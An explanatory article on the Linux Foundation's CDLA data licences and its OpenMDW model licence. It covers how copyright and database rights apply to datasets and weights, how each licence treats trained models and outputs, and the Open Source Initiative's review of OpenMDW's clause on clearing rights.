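# Linux Foundation licences for AI data and models: CDLA and OpenMDW

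## Why the Linux Foundation wrote licences for data and models

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit, founded in 2000, that hosts software projects which many companies and volunteers develop together. These include the Linux operating system and PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. The foundation has also written two families of standard licences for AI. The Community Data License Agreement (CDLA) covers datasets, and OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) covers trained models along with the data, code and documents released with them.

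### What a licence does

Someone who writes a program normally holds the copyright in it, and others need permission to copy or alter it. A licence gives that permission and sets the conditions. Open source licences come in two broad kinds. A permissive licence, such as the MIT License or the Apache License 2.0 (Apache-2.0), lets anyone use, change and share the work, usually on condition that they keep the notices. A share-alike or copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License, also requires anyone who shares a changed version to do so on the same terms. A company can therefore put MIT-licensed code into a closed product, but not code under the GNU licence.

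These conditions have force because they rest on copyright. A person who breaks the terms of a software licence has no permission to copy, so the owner can sue for infringement. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that without copyright, a licence is at most a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads the same file from a third party has agreed to nothing. This rarely matters for software, since courts have long treated code as copyrightable, but it matters a great deal for data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves).

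### Which rights cover data and weights

The law on data varies by country. In the United States, copyright can cover a creative selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves, and in 1991 the Supreme Court refused protection to an ordinary telephone directory. European Union law adds a database right, which protects substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents even where copyright does not apply. The United States has no equivalent. The Linux Foundation's *Permissive Version 2.0 FAQ* gives the example of a set of common weather statistics in a standard format, which copyright may not cover in some countries. A company that receives such a file may not know whether it needs permission to use it.

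Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably does not cover model weights, for two reasons. Copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the training data and the method, an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works that a machine produces without human creative input, and the same reasoning seems to apply to weights. US copyright law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

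Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though it is just as unreadable as a file of weights. Henderson and Lemley argue that the two differ because object code is translated from something a programmer wrote by hand, while weights are not.

European lawyers are no more certain. The law firm Sidley Austin, in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), calls copyright in weights doubtful and notes that the EU's top court has never ruled on it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues for protection under the database right instead. A weights file is a collection of separate values that a user can look up one by one, and the EU court has read "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map. The investment test is harder to meet, because it counts money spent on collecting existing material but not on creating new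 material, and training looks very much like creation. The post argues that training reorganises information already in the data, which is the weakest step in its case. Even if a court accepted that step, only makers based in the EU would hold the right. It would last 15 years, though substantial new investment could start a new term.

The European Patent Office treats a machine learning model as a mathematical method, which is patentable only as part of a technical solution to a technical problem. A patent might therefore cover a technique that a model uses even if no right covers the weights file. Trade secret law can protect weights that a company keeps secret, but publishing them generally ends that protection.

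Other people may also hold rights in what a model contains. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were copies. The publisher of such a model cannot give permission on a songwriter's behalf, whatever licence it picks.

So a single release may involve several rights, some of which may turn out not to exist. *For Approval* (Colagioia, 2026) quotes a participant in the review of OpenMDW by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves licences as open source. The participant wrote that nobody yet knows "what, if any, legal regime might protect models". If no right covers the weights, a share-alike or restrictive licence may be largely unenforceable. A permissive licence loses much less, because its main use is to assure users that they have permission under whatever rights the publisher turns out to hold.

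### Why MIT and Apache-2.0 fit poorly

Developers often release model weights under software licences. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in January 2026. Of these, 223 were under Apache-2.0 and 63 under MIT. Including a few less common licences, 61.4% had permissive terms.

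Open-source software licences can leave it unclear what a user may do with a model. The MIT License gives permission to deal in "this software and associated documentation files", and a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are not obviously either. Apache-2.0 covers copyright and patents but not database rights. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) says that a user who receives weights under Apache-2.0 may not know whether the licence covers them, what rights it leaves over the model's outputs (the text, code or images it generates), or how trade secrets and data licences affect reuse. Software terms are also hard to apply to models. Programmers have a fair idea of what it means to modify or merge code, but it is much less clear whether a second model trained on the first one's outputs is a derivative of it.

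How much harm this does in practice is unclear. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Model Openness Framework* that a developer could wait until its model was widely used and then demand royalties, relying on a right that the software licence never mentioned. They cite no case of this and describe the area as legally untested. Outside the Linux Foundation, Gatto (2025), in the law-firm commentary *AI Drives Need For New Open Source Licenses*, also finds most open source licences a poor fit because AI involves more than software.

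Chae and colleagues agree that the fit is bad, but mainly because they want developers to be able to forbid dangerous uses, and permissive licences don't let them. OpenMDW doesn't address this objection, since it is also a permissive licence.

### The 2017 data licences

The CDLA was the first of the two licence projects. The Linux Foundation (2017) launched it in Prague on 23 October 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The stated aim was for people and organisations to share data as easily as they already shared open source code. Machine learning tools had improved quickly, and the difficulty was now assembling enough data for them. The announcement gave road transport as one example. A self-driving car can produce nearly a gigabyte of data every second, and carmakers, suppliers and public authorities might improve safety and maintenance by pooling their data. The other examples were climate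 modelling and local government records such as building permits.

Companies had reason to hesitate before sharing useful data, because they could not be sure what recipients would be entitled to do with it or whether they themselves would be liable for errors. The Linux Foundation intended a standard agreement, with familiar permissions and disclaimers, to reduce both doubts. Mark Radcliffe, a lawyer at DLA Piper who supported the launch, described the legal protection and licensing of data as still "in its infancy".

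The drafters also wanted to avoid repeating a problem from the early years of open source, when many companies wrote their own licences. These were often nearly alike but different enough that lawyers struggled to say which code could be combined. *Please Welcome the Community Data License Agreement*, an October 2017 post by an adviser whose long-term clients included the Linux Foundation, warned that owners of datasets had begun to do the same. In its context document for the CDLA, the Linux Foundation likewise set out to avoid "license proliferation" by offering a small number of familiar forms. It deliberately kept privacy rules out of the licence text because they differ between countries and change over time, leaving them to the law and to the groups that look after each dataset.

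In-house lawyers from Linux Foundation member companies wrote the first version with help from outside counsel. They produced two agreements for different purposes, one permissive and one share-alike, which they called "Sharing". Eben Moglen of the Software Freedom Law Center hoped that share-alike terms would "help us resist over-concentrated ownership" of data, while a company that only wanted its data used widely had little need for such terms.

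Many people already used Creative Commons licences for datasets, and the Linux Foundation's *Enabling Easier Collaboration on Open Data* (2021) presents the CDLA as an addition to those licences, not a criticism of them. According to the paper, organisations had struggled to determine whether conditions on open data also applied to AI models built from it. The CDLA expressly leaves such models free of those conditions.

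The first version of the CDLA only partly achieved its aim of preventing duplicate data agreements. Some users found even the permissive agreement too complex for non-lawyers, and in 2019 Microsoft published a shorter data agreement of its own. Microsoft then gave its agreement to the CDLA project, and the two efforts merged into CDLA-Permissive-2.0, which was released in June 2021 and is less than a page long.

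### From the Model Openness Framework to OpenMDW

OpenMDW grew out of an attempt to grade how open AI models are. By 2024 many developers were calling their models "open source" while publishing little more than weights, sometimes under terms that restricted use. Critics called this "openwashing". White and colleagues proposed the Model Openness Framework (MOF) as a remedy. It divides a model release into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. The lowest, Class III, requires the model's architecture, its final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I adds the training datasets, a research paper and weights saved at intermediate stages of training.

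To count towards a class, a component generally had to carry an open licence suited to its type:

| Kind of material | Examples | Licence under the 2024 MOF |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Architecture, training and inference code | Any OSI-approved software licence |
| Weights | Final and intermediate parameters | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; OSI-approved licences accepted |
| Training datasets | Text, images, labels | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC-BY-4.0 (a Creative Commons licence) preferred; any terms accepted |
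| Documentation | Model cards, technical reports | CC-BY-4.0 preferred |

White and colleagues classed weights as data, which is how a licence written for datasets became the recommended one for models.

The scheme was legally tidy but laborious to follow. A developer was supposed to store architecture and weights in separate files, include the full text of every licence that applied, and add a file listing each component's location and licence. In *For Approval*, the Linux Foundation's submission to the OSI, Dolan (2026) reports that academic researchers who wanted to use the MOF found it complicated to work out which licence applied to which component, and asked for one licence to cover everything. Dolan gives no numbers and is arguing for the licence that resulted, but the MOF's instructions make the complaint easy to believe.

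The Linux Foundation responded with OpenMDW. Caldeira (2025) explains in *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* that a developer can now put one licence file at the top of a release to cover everything there that has no other licence. This addresses only half of what the MOF measures, because OpenMDW opens up whatever a developer chooses to publish but does not oblige anyone to publish more. Weights released alone under OpenMDW would be permissively licensed but still fall short of Class III.

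The other aim was to offer an alternative to the licences that AI companies were writing for themselves. Some of these forbid using a model's outputs to train other models, or require users to negotiate a new licence once a certain condition is met. In *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge*, White (2025) complains that "bespoke, incompatible licenses" are spreading, which limits reuse and leaves developers unsure of their legal position. In Chae and colleagues' sample, 17.8% of models, including Meta's Llama models, had custom licences with rules on acceptable use.

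The companies had reason to restrict use, since a developer has few other means of discouraging misuse once weights are public. But in 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms, even where people had plainly broken them. If that is still true, a developer that moves to a permissive licence gives up less control than its old terms appeared to give it.

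The Linux Foundation names Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and the PyTorch Foundation as contributors to OpenMDW. Meta thus helped write a permissive alternative to the kind of licence it used for Llama. OpenMDW also had a link to the MOF, whose lead author, Matt White, was the PyTorch Foundation's executive director when OpenMDW appeared.

### Timeline

- **October 2017:** The Linux Foundation launches the CDLA in Sharing and Permissive versions.
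- **June 2021:** CDLA-Permissive-2.0, a much shorter text, replaces the first permissive version for new releases.
- **2025:** The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation release OpenMDW-1.0.
- **May 2026:** The Linux Foundation (2026) releases OpenMDW-1.1, and the chipmaker Nvidia announces that it will use the licence for several model families.
- **August 2026:** The Linux Foundation asks the OSI to approve OpenMDW-1.1 as an open source licence.

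## How the CDLA treats datasets and the models trained on them

The three CDLA licences are Sharing-1.0 and Permissive-1.0, both from 2017, and Permissive-2.0, from 2021. All three put conditions on sharing the data but not on the results of analysing it, including trained models.

### Sharing-1.0

The Linux Foundation's share-alike data licence, the *Community Data License Agreement*, Sharing version 1.0, lets anyone who receives the data use and publish it. Use includes copying, studying, adapting and analysing the data, by people or machines. The agreement licenses any copyright and European database rights in the data. It is also a contract, which users accept by exercising the rights it grants. Users may therefore have obligations even where the data consists of unprotected facts, though someone who never agreed to the terms would not.

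Obligations begin only when a user publishes the data, which means giving access to anyone outside the user's company, its affiliates and its contractors. The Linux Foundation points out that this is broader than "distribution" in many software licences, because remote access counts. A firm that lets customers study the data on its own server has published it, even if the customers never receive a copy.

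Anyone who publishes the data must:

- release it under an unmodified Sharing-1.0 and supply the agreement's text, its name or a link;
- put prominent notices on any files they have changed;
- keep existing credits to the data's providers, including legal notices and, where practical, links.

A user who publishes the data must license all of it under Sharing-1.0, even after correcting, deleting, rearranging or adding entries. The user cannot ban commercial use of the additions or restrict them to one platform or industry.

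Everyone who publishes data under the agreement also states that they took reasonable care to ensure that they had the right to publish it and that doing so broke no promise of privacy or confidentiality. A user loses the licence if they breach the terms and do not fix the problem within a reasonable time, or if they sue a provider or another recipient over the data, except for breach of the agreement itself.

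### Permissive-1.0

The Linux Foundation's *Community Data License Agreement*, Permissive version 1.0, repeats most of this word for word. The main difference is that users may publish the data, changed or unchanged, under a licence they choose, as long as recipients also get the CDLA's text, its name or a link to it. A company could therefore merge the data with its own records and sell the combination on closed terms, but it would still have to mark the files it had changed and keep every credit.

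Both 2017 agreements let users switch to later versions. Since Permissive-2.0 does not require credit, a provider who chose Permissive-1.0 to receive credit can no longer count on it.

### What version 2.0 simplified

The Linux Foundation's *Community Data License Agreement*, Permissive version 2.0, lets a recipient use, modify and share the data. The only condition is that anyone who shares the data must make the text of the agreement available with it. The foundation's *CDLA-Permissive-2.0 Compatibility with Other Licenses* treats a link beside the dataset as enough to meet this condition.

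| | Sharing-1.0 | Permissive-1.0 | Permissive-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms for shared data, changed or not | Sharing-1.0 only | Publisher's choice | Publisher's choice |
| Licence text | Text, name or link | Text, name or link | Text must be available |
| Credit to providers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Notice of changes | Required | Required | Optional |
| Provider's assurance of reasonable care | Yes | Yes | No |
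| Licence ends if the user sues over the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions on trained models | None, if they contain little of the data | None, if they contain little of the data | None |

Of all the requirements, users most wanted to drop attribution. VentureBeat's *Linux Foundation unveils new permissive license for open data collaboration* explains that if thousands of contributors pool their data and everyone uses the whole pool, one list of credits is enough. But anyone who splits the pool, or mixes part of it with another dataset, has to work out which credits belong to which records. Analytics India Magazine's *The Linux Foundation Launches New License Agreement For Open-Source Datasets* quotes Steve Winslow of the Linux Foundation as saying that data often has few intellectual property rights attached, so authorship matters less than it does in software. The Linux Foundation still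 encourages users to give credit, because knowing where a dataset came from is part of its value.

Version 2.0's shorter text has drawbacks for recipients. Version 1.0 names copyright and database rights, while 2.0 grants permission to use, modify and share, and relies on that wording to cover whatever rights exist. Version 2.0 also drops the provider's assurance of reasonable care, which the Linux Foundation had presented as an advantage of 1.0 because it made users more confident in relying on the data. The foundation describes 2.0 as "data provider-friendly".

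Many publishers may fail to meet even the one remaining condition. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets whose owners had labelled them with a permissive software licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD), and 96.5% lacked the full licence text. The audit did not cover the CDLA, and a link is easier to supply than a full text, but publishers who only pick a licence from a menu may well neglect both. Among models trained on datasets that did have a complete licence and copyright notice, only 27.59% kept the notice. This suggests that many people were already ignoring attribution conditions like the one dropped from version 2.0.

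### The rule on trained models

Two definitions in version 1.0 cover training. "Computational Use" is any analysis of the data, such as a search for patterns, correlations or inferences. "Results" are the "outcomes or outputs" that a user obtains from Computational Use. Neither definition mentions machine learning models, but training fits the definition of Computational Use, and the Linux Foundation says the distinction between data and Results is particularly relevant to AI.

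Neither 2017 licence places obligations or restrictions on using or publishing Results. Both also exclude Results from their definitions of added and modified data, which makes it hard to argue that a model is a changed version of the dataset. A company can therefore train on data under Sharing-1.0 and sell the model on closed terms, or keep it secret, without crediting anyone. Share-alike software licences go further, since they generally also apply to programs built from the licensed code. The drafters expected both providers and users to choose Sharing-1.0 partly because it placed no conditions on the results of analysis.

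Under version 1.0, a Result may contain no more than a "de minimis portion" of the data, meaning a trivial amount. According to the Linux Foundation, this limit allows small snippets but prevents a user from producing a "result" that could replace the dataset. There is no fixed percentage, because the amount depends on the size of the original. The reason for including the data also matters. Snippets that serve one particular analysis may qualify as Results, but a program that picks out a dataset's generally most popular records is not producing Results.

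This creates a problem for models that memorise training examples. A model that can recite a few hundred records out of a million is probably within the limit, but a model trained repeatedly on a small dataset until it can reproduce most of the records probably exceeds it, and publishing that model might count as publishing the data. Under Sharing-1.0, the seller could have to offer its customers share-alike terms, at least for the memorised material. The agreement does not settle whether a model "includes" data that exists only as patterns in its weights, and the Munich ruling on memorised song lyrics concerned copyright, not the wording of the CDLA.

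Permissive-2.0 avoids the problem by not limiting how much of the data a Result can contain. It defines Results as "any outcome obtained by computational analysis of Data" and gives machine learning models and their insights as examples. A model therefore remains a Result however much it has memorised, and its seller does not even have to supply the licence text. The Linux Foundation intended this. In its FAQ, it acknowledges that some models return parts of their training data, but says this should not count as sharing the data. The FAQ is not part of the agreement, but the agreement's wording supports that view. If a court disagreed, the seller would have broken only the duty to provide the text. The stakes are higher under the share-alike agreement, Sharing-1.0, which still has the old limit because the 2021 rewrite covered only the permissive agreement.

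This definition is broad enough to allow generous readings. Overture Maps Foundation, a mapping project whose founding members include Meta and Microsoft, publishes some of its data under Permissive-2.0. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* counts as Results any maps that people make from this data, as well as a company's own records once the company has used computational analysis to supplement them with Overture's. On that reading, a business directory could fill in thousands of missing addresses from Overture and pass them on without the licence text, which is hard to distinguish from sharing the data. Other providers might not accept this reading, and version 1.0's limit on how much of the original data Results can contain would often rule it out.

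### A worked example

Suppose a company downloads a million labelled photographs of street signs and corrects 40,000 of the labels. It trains a sign-recognition model on the corrected set, sells the model to carmakers and publishes the photographs with the corrected labels.

Under Sharing-1.0, neither correcting the labels nor training a model creates any obligation while the dataset stays inside the company. The model is a Result unless it contains more than a trivial amount of the data, which is unlikely for a program that only recognises signs, so the company can sell it on any terms without naming the dataset. If the company shares the corrected dataset, it must do so under Sharing-1.0, mark the changed files, keep the original credits and supply the agreement or a link to it. It also becomes a data provider and has to give the assurance of reasonable care. Competitors can then use the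 40,000 corrections, including in commercial products.

Under Permissive-2.0, the company is equally free to sell the model, however much the model has memorised. It can publish the corrected set on its own terms, including a paid licence that forbids copying its corrections, as long as it also makes the text of Permissive-2.0 available. Competitors could still get the photographs, with the 40,000 errors, from the original source.

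Under either agreement, the company could also sell the model and never publish its corrections. Sharing-1.0 can therefore counter the concentrated ownership that worried Eben Moglen only for datasets that companies decide to publish. It does not restrict the model, which in this example is the product that makes money.

### Rights that the licence cannot clear

A provider can license only the rights it holds. If someone else owns the copyright in the street-sign photographs and never agreed to their release, that person can still sue the company that trained on them. Under version 1.0, the provider promises only that it took reasonable care, and under Permissive-2.0 it gives no warranty of title or non-infringement. Both versions also disclaim the provider's liability for damages, so a company that loses such a case is unlikely to recover the cost.

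In the United States the company might rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Jewitt and colleagues note that courts decide fair use case by case, and that two 2025 cases about AI training, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, had different outcomes. The CDLA does not affect this question, because Permissive-2.0 leaves users free to do whatever a legal exception already allows but cannot create an exception to someone else's rights.

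Privacy raises the same difficulty, because a person whose name or face appears in a dataset is usually not a party to the licence and has given up no rights under it. Version 1.0 makes users responsible for complying with privacy and data protection law. The Linux Foundation warns that users of this version cannot pass on a dataset if they know that someone else has put personal or confidential information into it. Version 2.0 does not mention privacy, but the Linux Foundation lists the release of corporate data "that does not contain personal data" among its typical uses.

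### Comparison with CC-BY-4.0

Like Permissive-2.0, the Creative Commons attribution licence CC-BY-4.0 allows commercial use and changes, but it has more conditions for sharing. Anyone who shares the material must keep the creator's name and any copyright notice, link to the source where practical, and indicate any changes.

The larger difference is that Permissive-2.0 has a one-sentence clause exempting trained models from its conditions, and CC-BY-4.0 has none. Under CC-BY-4.0, a developer therefore has to decide whether a model contains or adapts the licensed material and, if so, how to credit what may be millions of creators. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* lists attribution among the difficulties of applying such licences to training data. CC-BY-4.0 suits providers who care most about credit, though they cannot be sure that models trained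 on their data will carry it.

People can combine CDLA-Permissive-2.0 data with CC-BY-4.0 data. According to the Linux Foundation, someone who adds CC-BY-4.0 material to a Permissive-2.0 dataset must keep the Creative Commons credits for that material, and someone who adds Permissive-2.0 material to a CC-BY-4.0 dataset must make the CDLA text available. A dataset labelled Permissive-2.0 may therefore contain portions that require attribution, so a developer who wants the CDLA's simple rule on training needs to check where each portion came from.

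### Who uses the CDLA

IBM and Microsoft adopted Permissive-2.0 on the day of its release, 22 June 2021. IBM began with Project CodeNet, a collection of 14 million code samples for training models to search, classify and translate programs. It planned to move its other public datasets to the licence. VentureBeat also named IBM's NOAA JFK dataset and its data on airline punctuality.

The Linux Foundation listed five datasets from Microsoft Research:

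- Hippocorpus, a set of short diary-like stories about remembered and imagined events;
- Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence, which tracks beliefs and sentiment about AI in texts over time;
- Xbox Avatars Descriptions, written by gamers;
- Dual Word Embeddings, which Microsoft trained on queries to its Bing search engine;
- GPS Trajectory, with 17,621 routes covering about 1.2 million kilometres.

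Dual Word Embeddings was closer to a model than to a conventional dataset, because a program learns embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Three years later, the Model Openness Framework recommended the same licence for model weights.

Overture Maps is the largest current user for which figures are available. Its first release, in July 2023, put more than 59 million places, such as shops and landmarks, under Permissive-2.0, according to the Linux Foundation's *Overture Maps Foundation Releases First World-Wide Open Map Dataset*. Meta and Microsoft supplied the data. Google's catalogue page *Overture Maps* now puts the number at more than 64 million, with monthly releases.

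The Overture Maps Foundation prefers Permissive-2.0 "whenever possible", but its sources' terms often prevent this. In December 2025, its *Attribution and Licensing* listed places data from Meta, Microsoft and three smaller companies under Permissive-2.0, and places data from Foursquare under Apache-2.0. Roads, buildings, administrative boundaries and the base map were under the Open Database License, a share-alike licence, because they drew on OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map. Address data was under various national and local terms.

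It is harder to tell how common the CDLA is among AI datasets generally. The AI Alliance's *The Dataset Catalog* (2025) looked at about 554,000 datasets on Hugging Face in October 2025. Of the 493,000 whose metadata it could query, 370,000 named no licence, and about 95,000 had an identifiable permissive licence or were in the public domain. Two software licences, MIT and Apache-2.0, together account for 53.5% of the datasets that do name a licence, according to a figure cited by Jewitt and colleagues. The CDLA shares the rest with Creative Commons and every other licence, so most people who publish AI datasets have evidently not adopted it, even though it addresses training more directly than software licences do.

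## How OpenMDW covers weights, data, code and outputs

The CDLA frees a trained model from the conditions on its training data, but the developer still has to choose a licence for the model. The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW for that purpose. Version 1.1, which Dolan included in his submission to the OSI, has fewer than 500 words. It differs substantively from version 1.0 only in the clause that ends a user's licence if the user sues over the material, so the terms described here apply to both versions.

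### Model Materials

As with the 2017 data licences, a user accepts the agreement by using the rights it grants. It covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more machine learning models, including their architecture and parameters, and any related data, documentation and software that the publisher provides under the same agreement.

Publishers decide which parts of a release to put under OpenMDW. The Linux Foundation gives the example of a developer who puts a model's code and parameters under OpenMDW and its datasets under a Creative Commons licence. Users can also reuse parts of a release separately. Dolan points out that someone might use the data-processing code with a different model, or with no model at all, so OpenMDW also has to work as an ordinary software licence.

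Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, found the definition unclear about where a release ends. The definition allows for several models, and a publisher might put weights on Hugging Face and documentation somewhere else. He asked whether Model Materials could include everything the publisher ever issues under OpenMDW. Dolan replied that each release has its own agreement, which covers only what the publisher provided in that release. Several models share one agreement only if the publisher ships them as a set. Dolan agreed that publishers should make the boundary clear, and said the foundation could publish guidance asking them to list the contents of each release.

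### The permission and its one condition

The publisher gives users permission, free of charge, "to deal in the Model Materials without restriction". The phrase follows the MIT License, but OpenMDW also names copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. This list addresses the uncertainty over weights. If a European court decided that a weights file was a protected database, a user would already have permission under the database right, provided the publisher held that right.

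Including trade secrets in the list adds little. Dolan himself calls a trade secret claim over openly published material "close to a contradiction". The permission does not cover trademarks, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* notes, so a company that modifies a model gains no right to sell it under the original maker's brand.

Anyone who distributes any portion of the Model Materials must include a copy of the agreement and keep the copyright and origin notices that apply to that portion. The agreement does not require share-alike licensing.

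| | MIT | Apache-2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Software and its documentation | Mainly software | Models, data, documentation and software |
| Rights named | None | Copyright and patent | Copyright, patent, database and trade secret |
| Duties when sharing | Keep the licence and copyright notice | Keep the licence and notices, carry over any NOTICE file, mark changed files | Keep the licence and applicable notices |
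| Outputs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No restrictions or obligations |

Fontana doubts that these differences justify a new licence. He told TechTarget that it was "fairly straightforward" to apply the more permissive software licences to models, and that he saw no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache-2.0. He is probably right about code, but OpenMDW is more useful for datasets and weights, especially in Europe, because it covers the database right.

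### Outputs

OpenMDW places no restrictions or obligations on using, changing or sharing a model's outputs. Brian Behlendorf, a co-founder of the Apache Software Foundation, thought this hardly needed stating. In a June 2025 message, he compared a model to the compiler gcc and the office suite LibreOffice, since people don't expect LibreOffice's licence to govern the letters they write with it. Winslow (2025) replied for the Linux Foundation in *OpenMDW license*.

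Model users have more reason to ask about outputs, because several AI companies have put conditions on them. Dolan gives those conditions as one reason for the clause. Even if the clause only confirms what would be true without it, it saves a company's lawyers from working that out.

The clause removes only restrictions that OpenMDW itself might have imposed, not other people's rights in anything that a model reproduces.

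The agreement does not define "outputs", so it is unclear whether the term covers a new model trained on a dataset that was released alongside the original model. The new model is arguably an output "generated by using the Model Materials", but the CDLA is clearer because it lists models among its Results. The difference would matter mainly if the new model had memorised much of the data, because OpenMDW's duties apply only to someone who distributes part of the Model Materials.

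### A worked example

Suppose a firm downloads a language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on insurance contracts. It sells the tuned model to insurers and also sells contract summaries the model writes. It then trains a smaller model on those summaries and releases that too.

The table compares the firm's duties under OpenMDW-1.1 with those under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

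| Step | OpenMDW-1.1 | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model privately | Nothing | Follow Meta's use policy |
| Sell copies of the tuned model | Include the agreement and applicable notices | Include the agreement and a notice file, display "Built with Llama", start the model's name with "Llama" |
| Sell the summaries | Nothing | Follow the use policy when generating them |
| Release a second model trained on the summaries | Nothing | Start the model's name with "Llama" |

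Under OpenMDW, the firm can sell the tuned model on its own terms, including a ban on copying its improvements. It might argue that it need not include a notice because fine-tuning changed every weight, leaving no "portion" of the original. The agreement does not define "portion", but including a text file is so easy that the firm would have little reason to argue the point. If the firm kept the tuned model on its own servers and let insurers use it online, it would probably have no obligations under the agreement, since OpenMDW has no rule on remote access like the one in CDLA-Sharing-1.0.

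The two licences differ most on the second model. Under OpenMDW, the firm can give it any name and any licence, or keep it secret. Under the Llama 4 licence, its name must begin with "Llama", even though it may contain none of Meta's weights. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the firm therefore need not also display "Built with Llama". The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences did not allow users to train other models on outputs at all. Meta relaxed the rule with Llama 3.1.

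A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission from Meta to use it. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants companies based in the European Union no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

NVIDIA's older licences would have prohibited the firm's last step. NVIDIA (2023) barred users of its AI Foundation Models from using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model, except NVIDIA's own models and their derivatives. A later licence extended the ban to any other AI model unless NVIDIA agreed in writing.

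NVIDIA had loosened some of its terms before it adopted OpenMDW. In its Open Model License, NVIDIA claimed no ownership of outputs, and the Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) issued in April had notice conditions much like those of Apache-2.0. For models that would otherwise have used that agreement, the main gain from OpenMDW is a standard text that other companies also use. Dolan told TechTarget that he thought NVIDIA wanted a simple licence "that everybody can understand", so it would have fewer questions to answer.

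### No restrictions on use

OpenMDW does not restrict what people use a model for. An army or a maker of surveillance software gets the same permission as a university, and only the law limits how they use the model.

Supporters of Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, think developers should keep more control. These licences let people use and change a model but forbid a list of harmful uses, and anyone who passes the model on must include the list. Supporters argue that developers often understand a model's dangers and limits better than its users, and cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. A licence also applies from the day of release, while legislation may take years. Meta similarly says Llama's terms balance open access with protections against misuse.

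Use restrictions are probably more effective against careless uses than malicious ones, because people who plan to use a model for crime are less likely to care about its licence. Meta's rule on critical infrastructure, for example, bars an electricity company from using Llama to help manage a city's grid. The company would probably obey, which could prevent a serious accident if it would otherwise have trusted the model too much.

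An open source licence cannot prohibit use in a particular field, such as running a power grid, even if the restriction is sensible. The sixth of the ten criteria in the Open Source Definition (OSD), which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists, forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. Dolan affirmed to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) that OpenMDW meets this criterion.

There is also a practical case for the rule. A company that combines components from ten publishers would otherwise have to follow ten lists of forbidden uses and decide what each one means. Fontana told TechTarget that such restrictions may be well intended but are "difficult to interpret". Meta, for example, has had to publish explanations of its Llama restrictions. A registered operator of critical infrastructure may use Llama, but not to operate the infrastructure. Someone who lives in the EU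 and works for a non-EU company may use the multimodal models for work, but not for personal projects. Researchers, governments and others whose planned use is prohibited or unclear can email Meta, which decides case by case.

NVIDIA (2025) forbade users of its community licence to bypass or weaken a model's safety guardrails. OpenMDW has no such ban, so a user may remove the guardrails. A publisher that wants a contractual right to object would need another licence.

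### Who clears other people's rights

Publishers provide Model Materials "as is". They do not promise that they own the material, that it is accurate or that it infringes nobody's rights, and they accept no liability. MIT and Apache-2.0 have similar disclaimers, but OpenMDW adds a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials, obtaining any consents they need and any investigation.

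Pamela Chestek, a lawyer taking part in the OSI review, objected to this paragraph in a reply to Dolan. Courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted works is lawful, and a publisher may not disclose what it trained on, so users could not clear the rights. The permission in OpenMDW is "subject to your compliance with this agreement", so if the paragraph creates a duty, a user who has not cleared every right is in breach and could lose the licence.

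In Chestek's scenario, a copyright owner sues the publisher for its part in a user's infringement. To limit its own liability, the publisher announces that the user's licence has ended because the user never cleared the rights, which would have been impossible to do. The user could lose a whole business as a result.

Dolan answered that the paragraph only allocates risk. It does not contain the words "you shall" or "you must", and it joins its three items with "or", whereas a list of duties would use "and". If the third item were a duty, every user would have to investigate a model before running it, which no known permissive licence requires. He also pointed to Apache-2.0, which makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether using or redistributing the work is appropriate.

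Chestek was not persuaded, because courts try to give every provision of a contract some effect. The "as is" disclaimer already protects the publisher, so a judge might look for an additional meaning in the extra paragraph. In a message that Dolan quotes in his reply, she cited a standard manual on contract drafting, which treats "is responsible for" as language of obligation and advises against it as confusing. She suggested replacing it with "It is recommended that you".

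Shuji Sado, who chairs Open Source Group Japan, had read the paragraph as Dolan did, but after rereading it he wrote in Dolan's thread that Chestek's concern had "some merit". Apache-2.0 uses similar words but does not mention clearing rights or performing due diligence. Sado proposed adding a sentence stating that nothing in the agreement independently requires users to obtain anyone's permission.

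Dolan accepted that this was "probably fair drafting criticism". He offered to explain the intended meaning in the OpenMDW FAQ and to take a clarifying sentence to the drafters. He preferred the FAQ explanation because models already released keep their original licence text, so a new version would not help their users.

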